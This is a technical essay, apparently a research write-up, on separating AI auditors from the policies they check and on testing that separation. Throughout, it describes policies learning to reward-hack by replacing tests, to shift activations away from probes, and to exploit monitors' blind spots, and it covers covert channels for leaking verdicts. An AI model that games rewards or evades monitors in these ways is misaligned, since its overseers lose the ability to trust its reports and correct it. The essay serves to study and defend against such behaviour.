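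Course slides from UC Davis (2026) give the usual advice, which is to eliminate a channel if possible and otherwise reduce its capacity as far as possible. The US criteria suggested ignoring channels below 0.1 bits per second and reducing those that developers could not eliminate to 1 bit per second or less. The guide acknowledges that no specific policy justifies these limits, and that even a channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. An auditor's PASS or FAIL is a single bit, which a channel at that rate could carry in ten seconds.

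Capacity can also be zero when the auditor strongly influences the policy. In the clipping example, an audit gradient that always has norm 4 carries no information, but it makes every policy update 40% smaller. Adding noise, a standard way to reduce capacity, would not undo this shrinkage. For one-way flow, how much the auditor changes the policy's weights or answers is therefore a better measure than bits per second.

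### Are the couplings too small to matter?

There is a reasonable case for ignoring rounding effects. Chu and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens stayed the same when the batch size changed. In four of their five models, the alternative token was always among the top three candidates, and the cached keys and values did not drift steadily apart before a token changed. Patodiya found that cache reuse on mathematics problems made some answers right and others wrong but did not detectably change overall accuracy. Ordinary traffic on a busy server also changes the batch size constantly, so the auditor's contribution would be hard to notice.

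But a small numerical difference can greatly affect a single task. Patodiya's agents sent the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so one changed token could alter a tool call and everything that followed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes the same problem in reasoning models, where rounding differences in early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary of that work, varying the hardware and batch size changed accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

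Small rounding differences can also disrupt training. Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, using one program to generate the responses and another to compute the updates. The two programs calculated slightly different probabilities for the same text, and the reward collapsed partway through the run. Training went smoothly when the team corrected for the mismatch or made the two calculations identical. The mismatch did not come from an auditor, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor's load would cause a collapse.

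Noise offers limited protection against a sender who is trying to communicate. Lampson pointed out that with a suitable code, a sender can get information through a noisy channel using any nonzero effect, however small. This matters less if the auditor isn't trying to communicate. Batch size depends mainly on whether the auditor is running and for how long, so it would reveal something about a verdict only if the two were related, for example because failing answers received longer reviews. The rounding effects of batch size are therefore unlikely to help the policy learn to hide misconduct.

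Rounding differences caused by running the auditor and policy on the same server still violate noninterference. A developer who leaves them on the same server can't claim that the auditor has no influence, but could claim that it affects answers only through rounding and report how often tokens change. That narrower claim would not cover joint clipping, which can change an update by 40% and can depend on the kind of behaviour the auditor is judging.

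## When the auditor's verdict is meant to change the policy

Even if developers closed every covert channel, they would still face a dilemma. An auditor is useless if its findings change nothing, but if its findings lead anyone to change the policy, noninterference fails at the widest scope, the whole course of development. Most developers would accept some influence of this kind, for example to avoid releasing a model that sabotages its work, but they want to prevent influence that teaches the policy to fool the auditor.

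### Rules for a limited exception

Rushby describes a similar problem in an encryption device. Messages enter on one side, called Red, and leave on the other, called Black. The body of each message must go through an encryption unit, while the address goes through a bypass so that the network can read it. A rule that Red must not interfere with Black would stop the device from working, because everything Black sends comes from Red. A rule that Red may interfere with Black would let unencrypted messages through.

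The solution is *intransitive noninterference*, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young. It lets one party influence another only through an approved intermediary. For an auditor, the intermediary could be the engineers, and the deletion test would then remove only audits that aren't followed by an action from the engineers. Suppose the auditor reviews a model on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the engineers' only action is to restart training on Tuesday evening. The test keeps the first two audits and deletes the third, and this deletion must not change the policy. Because the condition covers every history, including those in which the engineers do nothing, it still rules out an auditor that changes the policy directly, but it doesn't limit what the engineers may do with a verdict.

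Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, sort the rules for such exceptions by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where it happens and when. They mainly discuss secrets, but they suggest that the same four questions apply to *endorsement*, the counterpart for integrity, which lets less trusted data influence more trusted data. A developer could use these questions to limit an auditor as follows.

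| Question | Possible rule for an auditor |
|---|---|
| What? | Only PASS or FAIL may affect the policy, not the written review |
| Who? | A release team decides whether to act on a verdict, and the auditor cannot |
| Where? | Verdicts enter only through the script that chooses a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) |
| When? | Verdicts enter only after training has ended |

The first rule has an exact form. If v(a) stands for all the verdicts that auditor a returns, then:

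v(a) = v(a′) implies Θ(θ₀, e, a) = Θ(θ₀, e, a′)

If two auditors return the same verdicts, the policy must end up with the same final weights under either one. An auditor whose gradients reach the policy would fail this test, even if the developers are allowed to use its verdicts. Sabelfeld and Sands warn that without such a test, a permitted release of information can hide a forbidden one.

They also show why a rule about what to release may not be enough. If a system reveals four digits of a credit card number for each purchase, an attacker who chooses the digits can collect the whole number over several purchases. Similarly, one PASS or FAIL verdict reveals little about an auditor, but thousands may reveal what it tends to miss.

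### Five uses of a verdict

Developers can use a verdict in several ways, listed roughly in order of how much each lets the auditor shape the policy. The last column assumes no other channel exists.

| Use | What the verdict changes | Most information it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to people who leave the policy alone | Nothing in the policy | None |
| Blocking an answer | What the user receives, and perhaps the rest of the conversation | 1 bit per answer |
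| Choosing among eight checkpoints | Which weights the developers release | 3 bits |
| Restarting training | The seed, data or settings of the next run | 1 bit per run, or more if engineers use the written review |
| Rewarding or penalising the policy | The direction of each update | 1 bit per response, or more if the verdict is a score |

An auditor that chooses one of eight checkpoints passes on at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. If it had no part in training them, its choice can't create a policy that wasn't already among the eight. But even one bit can matter a great deal, because it is enough to choose between an honest model and a dishonest one.

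Using the auditor's verdicts as reward lets them influence the policy far more. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model on programming problems for 400 steps, with 256 responses at each step. A PASS or FAIL on every response could therefore pass up to 102,400 bits to the policy. Training also uses the verdicts to search for responses that score better, so it can find behaviour that no earlier checkpoint had.

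Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, would rule out this last use, on the view that developers should train only on a model's outputs and never on the technique they use to detect misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* is more permissive. It lists iterating or even training against a detector as a possible benefit of having one, especially if the detector is robust.

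### What a pass is worth

Suppose 10% of candidate models are bad, and an auditor fails 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 10 of the 100 bad models pass, along with 855 of the 900 good ones. The chance that a passing model is bad is therefore:

10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If the auditor caught only 60% of bad models, the figure would be 4.5%. *Calibrating alignment evals* similarly points out that a 97% pass rate on an alignment test means much less if the test's sensitivity is 60% than if it is 99%.

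Retrying doesn't necessarily weaken the evidence from a pass. If the developers discard each failed model and train a new one with an independent 10% chance of being bad, the first to pass still has a 1.2% chance of being bad, however many failed before it. That chance is higher if the retries are not independent or the policy adapts to the auditor.

| Situation | Chance that a passing model is bad |
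|---|---|
| One test of a new model | 1.2% |
| Up to 5 tests, with small patches between them | 4.4% |
| Up to 10 tests, with small patches between them | 6.7% |
| A pass after one failed run with a shared flaw | 17% |
| A pass after two failed runs with a shared flaw | 79% |
| Training against the auditor cuts detection to 30% | 7.6% |
| Training against the auditor cuts detection to 5% | 10% |

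The patched models illustrate repeated selection. After each fail, the developers make a small change that leaves a bad model bad but gives it another 10% chance of passing. Over ten tests, a bad model has a 65% chance of passing at least once, and a good model is almost certain to pass. With unlimited tests, every model eventually passes, so a pass is no evidence that a model is good, and the figure returns to 10%.

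The next two rows assume a 10% chance that the training method is flawed. If it is, every model it produces is bad; otherwise every model is good. A single fail raises the chance of a flaw to 67%, and one later pass lowers it only to 17%. A developer who reports the pass but not the earlier fails would make the model look much safer than it is.

The last two rows are based on a false alarm rate that stays at 5% and the assumption that training has not changed the share of bad models. Once the auditor fails good and bad models equally often, its verdict gives no information about whether a model is good or bad.

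### Selecting with a detector or training against it

The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that using a misalignment test to select models is fundamentally different from using it to train them. In its example, 90% of training ideas produce misaligned models, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers try ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead penalise the model during training for failing the test, the post estimates that the chance is about 10%, no better than without a test.

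The second figure assumes that every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour in weight space that is also misaligned but passes, so training would need only a small change to make the model pass. The post compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers to translate a sentence and finds someone who speaks French. The other advertises the test in advance, so the first passer-by looks up the translation. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the post acknowledges that its estimate for training is an intuition.

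In practice, developers use earlier results to decide what to try next rather than choosing ideas at random, so selection can also gradually favour models that exploit the test. The post acknowledges this but argues that such overfitting is usually much milder than the effect of training on the test. One commenter added that alignment ideas probably succeed or fail together, which is the problem of shared flaws described above.

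The longest reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects the general claim that developers should always keep a good test out of training. It starts from the same rule, written as odds:

odds of good after a pass = (good models' pass rate / bad models' pass rate) × odds of good before the test

Training against the auditor may lower the ratio of good models' pass rate to bad models' pass rate, but it may also increase the share of models that are good. With the figures used earlier, the odds that a model that passes is good are (0.95 / 0.10) × 9, or 85.5 to 1. Suppose training makes the auditor less reliable, and the ratio of pass rates falls from 9.5 to 2. If training also reduces the share of bad models from 10% to 1%, the odds rise to 198 to 1. If it reduces that share only to 5%, they fall to 38 to 1. With these figures, training against the auditor improves the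 odds only if it leaves fewer than about 2.3% of models bad.

The reply's arithmetic is right, but the two factors are hard to measure separately. After training against the auditor, developers see more passes whether the policy has improved or has learned to evade the auditor. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is tentatively open to such training but acknowledges that it partly rewards hidden misbehaviour.

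Cost also affects the choice. In the forum example only 18% of models pass, so selection would take five to six full training runs on average. At the reply's hypothetical cost of $10 billion per run, the average total would be about $56 billion. The reply therefore suggests using a good test on cheaper, disposable runs to find out which training methods work, instead of repeatedly sampling finished models.

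### What happens when monitors set the reward

Wong and colleagues tested what happens when a monitor's verdict affects the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming tasks that it could pass by replacing the tests, and repeated each experiment with ten seeds. One monitor was a probe on the policy's own activations, and another was a larger language model that judged the output. When either verdict led to a penalty, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

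The monitors' accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well they worked. The researchers also simulated monitors that made errors at random, which left the policy no pattern to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had started out equally or more accurate. The posterior calculation above therefore can't use a detection rate from before training if the policy has since trained against the auditor.

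A developer might keep a second auditor out of training to check the first, but this works only if the two make different mistakes. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the judge that set the penalty lost 43% of its accuracy, while three other judges that played no part in training lost between 30% and 34%. The researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might reduce this effect, but the result shows that keeping an auditor out of training does not necessarily make it independent.

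Stronger monitor signals generally suppressed more hacking but encouraged more evasion. The researchers tried three ways of using a verdict:

- *Screening* removed flagged responses from training without penalising them. With a probe, the policy did not learn to change its activations to avoid detection, though it could still hack in ways the probe already missed. With the language-model judge, screening had no benefit.
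- A fixed penalty applied whenever the monitor's score passed a threshold.
- A progressive penalty grew with the score, which gave the policy more information about the monitor. At the highest weight, 40% of these runs collapsed, and the policy produced only wrong answers.

A low rate of hacking doesn't prove that the monitor still works. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on examples of the actual hack from three earlier runs. This probe, too, prevented hacking in new runs, but the policy still learned to shift its activations away from what the probe detected. The researchers also reduced hacking without using a verdict, by making the training problems easier. With no monitor, 60% of runs on the easier problems ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hard problems.

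How the monitor influences the policy may also matter. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a test in which models were shown the same set of hacking responses before and after training. Monitors that had influenced the policy only through its reward still flagged nearly all of the responses after training. Monitors whose scores had been part of the policy's loss flagged none, across four types of monitor and three seeds. This suggests that gradients from a monitor are more damaging than rewards based on it. But because the responses were fixed, the test could not show whether the policy had learned new hacks that the monitor would miss. Wong and colleagues also found that a reward penalty alone could teach a policy to evade a probe.

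### Auditing only some responses

Developers often can't afford a thorough audit of every response. An October 2026 paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, analyses what happens when they audit only some. If an uncaught hack earns a reward of a, a caught one earns c, and the audit probability is π, the average reward for the hack is:

a + π(c − a)

Suppose an uncaught hack earns a reward of 1, a caught one earns 0, and the developers audit 25% of responses. The average reward for hacking is 1 + 0.25 × (0 − 1) = 0.75, which is still more than an honest failure earns if its reward is 0. At the same audit rate, a caught hack would have to earn −3 to bring the average for hacking down to 0.

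Li and colleagues prove that the expected gradient depends on the audit only through π(c − a), the audit probability times the change in reward. Auditing 25% of hacks and reducing their reward by 1 has the same expected effect as auditing 12.5% and reducing it by 2. Making audits rarer therefore doesn't bring a system closer to noninterference if the penalties grow to match. The result holds for a single update to a fixed policy, when the software subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. It doesn't hold exactly if the software also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, as many training methods do.

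The choice of penalty matters because the software compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group contains one hack with reward 1 and three honest failures with reward 0. The hack's advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If an audit reduces its reward to 0, all four responses are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the audit reduces it to −1, the advantage becomes −0.75, and the update discourages the hack as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

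A hack also gains most when few other responses in its group pass. With three hacks and one failure, each hack's advantage is only 0.25. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passes first. This nearly eliminated hacking within ten steps in all three runs on the programming tasks from Wong and colleagues, with a budget of about a third of passing responses. When they audited groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, between 36% and 52% of responses in the last ten steps were hacks. The targeted method failed when the budget fell to a tenth of passing responses.

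Audit methods designed to have the same average effect can produce policies that perform differently. On a second task, two methods designed to match the average effect of a full audit also suppressed hacking, but their policies scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on new problems than the policy from targeted audits. The policy from a full audit scored within about two points of the targeted one, so the extra randomness from auditing only some responses seems to have caused the loss.

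These experiments used a reliable check, such as a full set of tests, whose errors did not depend on the policy. A self-auditor might not meet that condition, because it can make the same mistakes as the policy. Li and colleagues warn that a check with blind spots would push the policy towards the errors the check misses. Auditing more often with such a check could make the problem worse.

### When the monitor learns too

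One way to prepare an auditor for an adaptive policy is to train the auditor against such a policy. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first trained a "Hacker" model to exploit a reward model while an auditor learned to detect the exploits from the reward model's activations. They then froze the auditor and multiplied the policy's reward by a factor based on the auditor's estimate that the response was genuine. For Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks, this reduced the rate of cheating from 56.9% under ordinary training to 18.4%, and the share of problems solved rose slightly. But the model had cheated only 3.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, so the auditor did not remove all the incentive to cheat.

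Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, let the auditor keep learning. In their model, the auditor decides whether an audit is worth the cost, and the policy decides whether misbehaviour is worth the risk. Let G be the policy's gain from misbehaving and D the difference between its reward for good behaviour and its reward when caught. The auditor earns C for catching misbehaviour and pays F for a false alarm and K for every audit. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour when:

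audit probability = G / D

probability of good behaviour = (C − K) / (C + F)

For example, with G = 0.5, D = 2, C = 1, F = 0.5 and K = 0.1, the auditor checks 25% of responses and the policy behaves well 60% of the time. If the developers raise the penalty D to 5, audits fall to 10%, but the policy still behaves well only 60% of the time. The harsher penalty discourages misbehaviour at first, but this makes audits less worthwhile, so the policy can then misbehave with less risk. Reducing F, the cost of a false alarm, from 0.5 to 0.1 would instead raise good behaviour to 82%.

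The balance is generally unstable, so training may not settle there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a controller that switched between eight sets of rewards, depending on how well the policy and auditor were doing together. They tested it with one 7-billion-parameter coding model as the policy and another as the auditor, each trained through an adapter. The policy could decline a problem, and the auditor could write a test to expose an error in the policy's code. Over 80 rounds, the share of responses with wrong solutions fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with the controller, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards.

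Each result came from a single training run. On a separate set of programming problems, the policy gave wrong solutions 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one trained with a simple fixed reward. But it also declined more problems and solved fewer overall. The auditor influenced when the policy answered as well as how often its answers were right, even though the two had separate adapters.

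## Which separation claims can be checked

Comparing the weight files would have confirmed that the policy and auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' work had separate adapters, but it would not have revealed that the auditor changed the policy through the reward. A test of separation covers only certain routes over a certain period, so its value depends on exactly what the developer has claimed. Most of the useful tests also require access to the policy's weights, the training code or the software that serves the model.

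### Comparing weight files

A developer can check whether training the auditor changed the policy's weights by hashing the weights before and after the training. SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If the codes from before and after match, the training left every weight unchanged.

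Anyone with both files can run this test. An outsider without them must rely on someone who has hashed the real files, because a developer could publish the same hash twice. If the developer publishes the first hash before the auditor's training starts, nobody can later substitute a different "before" file.

Comparing hashes shows only whether the file has changed, not by how much. A rounding error from merging and unmerging an adapter changes the hash as completely as a month of training would. The hash also covers only what is in the file, so a careful developer would also hash the running averages in normalisation layers, the prompt template and the sampling settings, which all affect answers.

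This test doesn't work if the policy trains alongside the auditor, because the policy's weights should change anyway. The tester then needs to know whether the auditor affected how they changed.

### Looking for gradient paths

Training software such as PyTorch records a graph of the operations that produced each loss and works backwards through it to compute gradients. A tester can follow the graph back from the audit loss and list every weight it reaches. If the list contains no policy weight, the audit loss has no gradient for the policy in that step, whatever the data.

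This is stronger evidence than a zero gradient, which may be a coincidence, as it was in the earlier shared-weight example when the audit target was 2.

The tester needs the training code and enough hardware to run a training step. If the code can take different branches at different steps, the check has to run at every step. Even then, it detects only gradients and misses joint clipping, skipped updates and training data chosen based on verdicts, because these happen outside the computation graph.

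### Repeating a step with different audit labels

Label randomisation can find some of the influence that the graph leaves out. The tester saves the complete training state just before a step, including the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generators and the position in the data. The tester then runs the step and hashes the policy's weights. Next, the tester restores the saved state, replaces the audit labels with random ones, and runs the step and hashes the weights again. If the labels have no effect on the policy, the two hashes are identical.

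In the shared-weight example, audit targets of 0 and 1 give weights of 0.6 and 0.8 under joint training, so the test fails. With a stop-gradient, the weight is 1 for both targets, so the test passes.

The test can also detect joint clipping. In the earlier clipping example, an audit gradient of norm 4 left the policy's gradient with norm 0.6. If random labels raise the audit gradient's norm to 6, the policy's gradient shrinks to 3/√45, or about 0.45. The policy's weights then differ, even though inspecting the graph would have revealed no path.

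Repeating only one step can miss delayed effects. If verdicts feed into the reward, new labels change the auditor in that step, but the changed auditor gives different verdicts only in later steps. The tester should therefore repeat several consecutive steps and include some extreme labels in case an effect appears only above a threshold. The tester also needs a run with no auditor to catch any influence that is the same for all labels.

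Privacy researchers already use a similar method. *Differential privacy* guarantees a limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of each possible output. Programs achieve this by adding random noise at certain steps. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb et al., 2026) describes a tool that runs such a program on two datasets differing in one record, with the same random numbers. In the second run, the tool replaces the outputs of the noise-adding steps with those recorded in the first. If a later value that should depend only on those outputs still changes, the data must have reached it by another route. The researchers audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations of the claimed guarantees.

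Recording and replaying would also work for an auditor whose PASS or FAIL verdicts developers are allowed to use. The tester could record the verdicts from one run, replay them in a second and randomise everything else about the auditor. If the policy's weights differ between the two runs, something other than the permitted verdicts has influenced them.

### Running the policy with the auditor on and off

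The equivalent test for answers is to fix the weights, prompts and random numbers, run the policy with the auditor on and then off, and compare the results. An adapter like that of Dietz and colleagues starts its review only after the answer is complete, so the test conversation must continue for at least one more turn to detect a review left in the cache. Comparing token probabilities is better than comparing only the text, because a small change in probability usually doesn't change the chosen token.

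Ordinary users can run this test only if the developer lets them switch the auditor off and fix the seed. Developers can run it, and so can examiners with access to the serving software. They should also run it on a version with a deliberate leak, such as one that keeps the review in the policy's cache. If that version also passes, the earlier passes are not evidence of separation.

### Two runs as one program

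Paired runs cover only the cases that someone tries. *Self-composition* is a way to prove that two runs agree in every case. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, combine a program with a copy of itself in which every variable has a new name. A claim about two runs of the original then becomes a claim about one run of the combined program. For a policy, the combined program would be:

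y = F(x, a)

y′ = F(x, a′)

if y ≠ y′, report an error

F, x and a have the same meanings as in the two-run definition. If no choice of x, a and a′ can produce the error, the policy satisfies noninterference. Standard tools for proving that a program never reaches an error can therefore prove noninterference. *ct-fuzz* (2019) uses the same construction for testing, by generating many inputs in search of one that triggers the error.

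*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) illustrates the method with a program that compares a guess with a secret password. Both copies of the program receive the same guess, but the password matches it in only one. The outputs differ, so the program reveals something about the password.

The method has scaled poorly. The same work quotes an early assessment by Terauchi and Aiken, who found that existing tools could not verify many realistic programs this way and expected little improvement. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to neural networks with up to 50 neurons, and one proof took nearly three hours. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and tried to prove that similar inputs always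 give similar outputs, which is also a claim about two runs. An earlier verifier solved 115 of the 817 problems and the paper's own method solved another 204, leaving about 61% unsolved within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. Even the largest of these networks is far smaller than a language model.

Results for computer hardware are more encouraging. *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proved noninterference for nine test cases built from real hardware designs, including parts of small processors and encryption circuits. It simplifies a proof by replacing a complicated component with a short fact about it, or by showing that certain parts of the two copies always match. A language model proposes each simplification, but a conventional solver has to prove it. With these simplifications, two proofs that had not finished in 12 hours took 56 and 13 seconds. The solver also found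 the leaks in deliberately leaky versions.

A similar simplification could make proofs about auditors practical. The proof could treat the whole policy as an unknown function and show only that the serving software gives it the same weights, tokens, cache and random numbers whether or not the auditor runs. Any function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so the proof wouldn't need to analyze billions of weights. The hard part would be verifying the serving software, which is large but much more like the programs that proof tools already handle. Because rounding can depend on batch size, the proof would have to either treat batch size as another input or assume routines whose results don't depend on it.

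AI has also made formal proofs much easier to produce. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), language models can keep generating candidate proofs, some of them wrong, and a separate program can check them. The paper warns that people must still review and test the specification, which is the statement that the proof establishes. If the specification leaves out the key-value cache, a correct proof would not rule out a leak through the cache.

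### How much determinism the tests need

A test that requires identical bits works only if two runs with the same inputs normally give identical bits. The tester should therefore first run the system twice with the auditor off. If those runs differ, a difference between runs with the auditor on and off does not by itself show that the auditor caused it.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism (getting the same result every time on the same machine) from reproducibility (getting it on different hardware too). A developer comparing two runs on one machine needs only determinism, but an outside examiner who repeats the developer's calculation on other hardware needs reproducibility, which is harder to achieve.

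Inference can often be deterministic without special settings. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got identical results from two standard programs after fixing the model of processor, the software versions, the number format, the batch size and the way the model was split between processors. The exceptions came from *atomic* additions, in which parallel parts of a processor add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Training is harder to make deterministic because some common gradient routines use atomic additions, though deterministic alternatives exist.

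Donaghy and colleagues showed that training can be made fully reproducible. They fixed the order of every operation while training a model with 1.6 billion weights, and they published a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a single step on ordinary hardware and compare the result with the published hash. On six servers, training was about five times slower than with optimised software. Hashing added about six seconds to each step and cut the training speed by a further 22%, though the researchers expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing.

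OPEN-1B had no auditor, but an outsider could use the same system to run a label-randomisation test, by replaying a step with different audit labels and comparing the result with the published hash. The developer would need to publish a separate hash for the policy's weights, because different labels should change the auditor's weights.

Inference can also use whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical hashes for a small Qwen model on Apple and AMD processors. It also reports that a run of a larger model split across six machines matched a run on one machine.

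### When runs are not repeatable

In a deterministic system, one changed answer when the auditor is turned on is enough to show that the auditor affects the output. Without determinism, answers can also differ by chance, so the tester has to check whether they differ more often between a run with the auditor on and one with it off than between two runs with it off. If 1% of off–off pairs differ, the tester needs about 160,000 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1% at the 5% significance level.

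Repeating whole training runs on that scale is rarely affordable. Tests of differential privacy face the same problem, because they compare models trained with and without a particular example. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier methods needed thousands or even millions of runs to get useful estimates, and presents a method that needs two if the tester can see every update to the model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reduces this to one by independently including or excluding each of many examples at random. A developer might similarly randomise the audit labels at some steps of a run and test whether those steps can be identified from the policy's updates.

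Tests of an auditor's influence can disprove a guarantee but not prove it, because they give only a lower bound on that influence. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a training method with a claimed privacy loss of at most 0.21, where lower is better. Comparing models trained with and without one added example showed that the real figure was above 2.79. A software bug caused the discrepancy. A claim that an auditor has no influence "by construction" could fail in the same way.

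### What 3,000 matching pairs prove

Suppose turning the auditor on changes the policy's response to a fraction p of prompts. If the tester chooses n prompts independently, the chance that every pair matches is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the auditor changed about 0.1% of responses, there would be a 5% chance that 3,000 pairs all matched. So if 3,000 pairs do all match, the tester can be 95% confident that the auditor changes fewer than about one response in 1,000. The *rule of three* approximates this upper limit as 3/n, where n is the number of pairs. Drug researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect.

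The 0.1% bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. In a system that gives a million answers a day, up to 1,000 could differ without exceeding this bound. If the auditor affects only one prompt in a million, a test of 3,000 pairs has a 0.3% chance of including an affected prompt.

The pairs must also be independent. Running 30 prompts with 100 seeds each gives 3,000 pairs but only 30 prompts, so the bound on the share of affected prompts is about 10%. A similar problem arises if the auditor's influence depends on its verdict. If the auditor fails 1% of answers, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 failed answers, and the bound for those is again about 10%. The tester should sample failed answers separately, because they are the cases in which a policy could learn what the auditor fails.

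*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a tester compares only final texts, the bound applies only to visible changes. The probabilities behind the texts may have changed much more often.

### Six claims

These methods can establish some claims about an auditor exactly and others only for a sample of cases. The remaining claims depend on records or trust.

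| Claim | Scope | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's weights are unchanged | The auditor's training | Compare hashes from before and after | Provable for the files compared |
| No audit gradient reaches the policy | One training update | Inspect the graph, then repeat the step with different labels | Provable from structure for the code inspected |
| The answer is the same with the auditor on or off | One response or a conversation | Prove that the serving software isolates the policy, or compare paired runs | Provable for some simple designs, otherwise testable on samples |
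| The verdict never enters the reward | Every training update | Trace the reward code's inputs, or change the verdict and recompute the reward | Provable if the reward code has no access to verdicts, otherwise testable on samples |
| Separate rewards keep a shared-weight self-report from affecting answers | Training updates and later answers | Change the report's reward and repeat the update, then compare answers with those of a control model | False as a guarantee, but the effect is measurable on samples |
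| Developers did not act on the findings | The whole course of development | Examine training records and who had access to verdicts | Rests on records and trust |

The claim about the reward takes little compute to test because the test requires no training. Redwood Research's proposed test of the reward code works here too, except that the tester switches the verdict from PASS to FAIL instead of changing the reasoning. But "never" covers every training environment, and Anthropic's leaks affected only some of them, so testing a few environments could miss a leak. A developer could make a stronger claim by running all reward code on a system that has no access to verdicts. An examiner would then need to check one barrier instead of hundreds of separate programs.

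The claim about self-reports fails because rewarding the report trains the same weights that produce the answers. A developer could claim only that the answers changed very little, using a control model like the one OpenAI trained for confessions as evidence.

Developers can make part of the last claim checkable by publishing a hash of the final weights before they run the auditor. The auditor's verdicts then can't have influenced those weights. But someone could still have run a similar auditor earlier, or the developers could have abandoned a previous model because it failed. Complete records of all training runs would help, although they might not show why an engineer made a particular choice.

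### When the deployed system differs from the tested one

A system can pass every test and still run differently in deployment. A developer might test the policy on a server with separate caches and later turn on cache sharing to save money. The public version may also store its weights less precisely, so its file and hash differ from those of the tested version. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that even splitting the same model across a different number of processors can change its answers. A new version of the auditor also needs new tests, unless the original proof covered every possible auditor.

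Cankaya's method could connect the tests to the deployed system. The developer logs real answers and the settings that produced them, and an examiner reruns a random sample and compares the results bit for bit. The examiner doesn't need identical hardware, because Cankaya built a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA processors on ordinary computers. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of the records, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

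An examiner can run a paired-run test on real traffic by regenerating the logged answers without the auditor. If a regenerated answer matches the logged one, the auditor did not affect that answer, unless the auditor's requests changed the batch size and therefore the rounding. A rerun at the logged batch size reproduces that effect, so the answers match anyway. To detect it, the examiner would have to use the batch size that the server would have had without the auditor.

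To check all six claims, an outside examiner would need:

- the policy's weight files from before and after the auditor's training, or permission to hash them on the developer's machines;
- the training code and the complete saved state for a sample of steps;
- the reward code for every environment, with the exact inputs it received in a sample of episodes;
- the serving software and its settings, a way to switch the auditor off, and logs that include seeds and batch sizes;
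- records of all training runs, including abandoned ones, and of who saw which verdicts and when.

The examiner should choose the samples after the developer has committed to the records, for example by publishing their hashes. If the developer chooses them, 3,000 matches prove only that the developer could find 3,000 cases that match.
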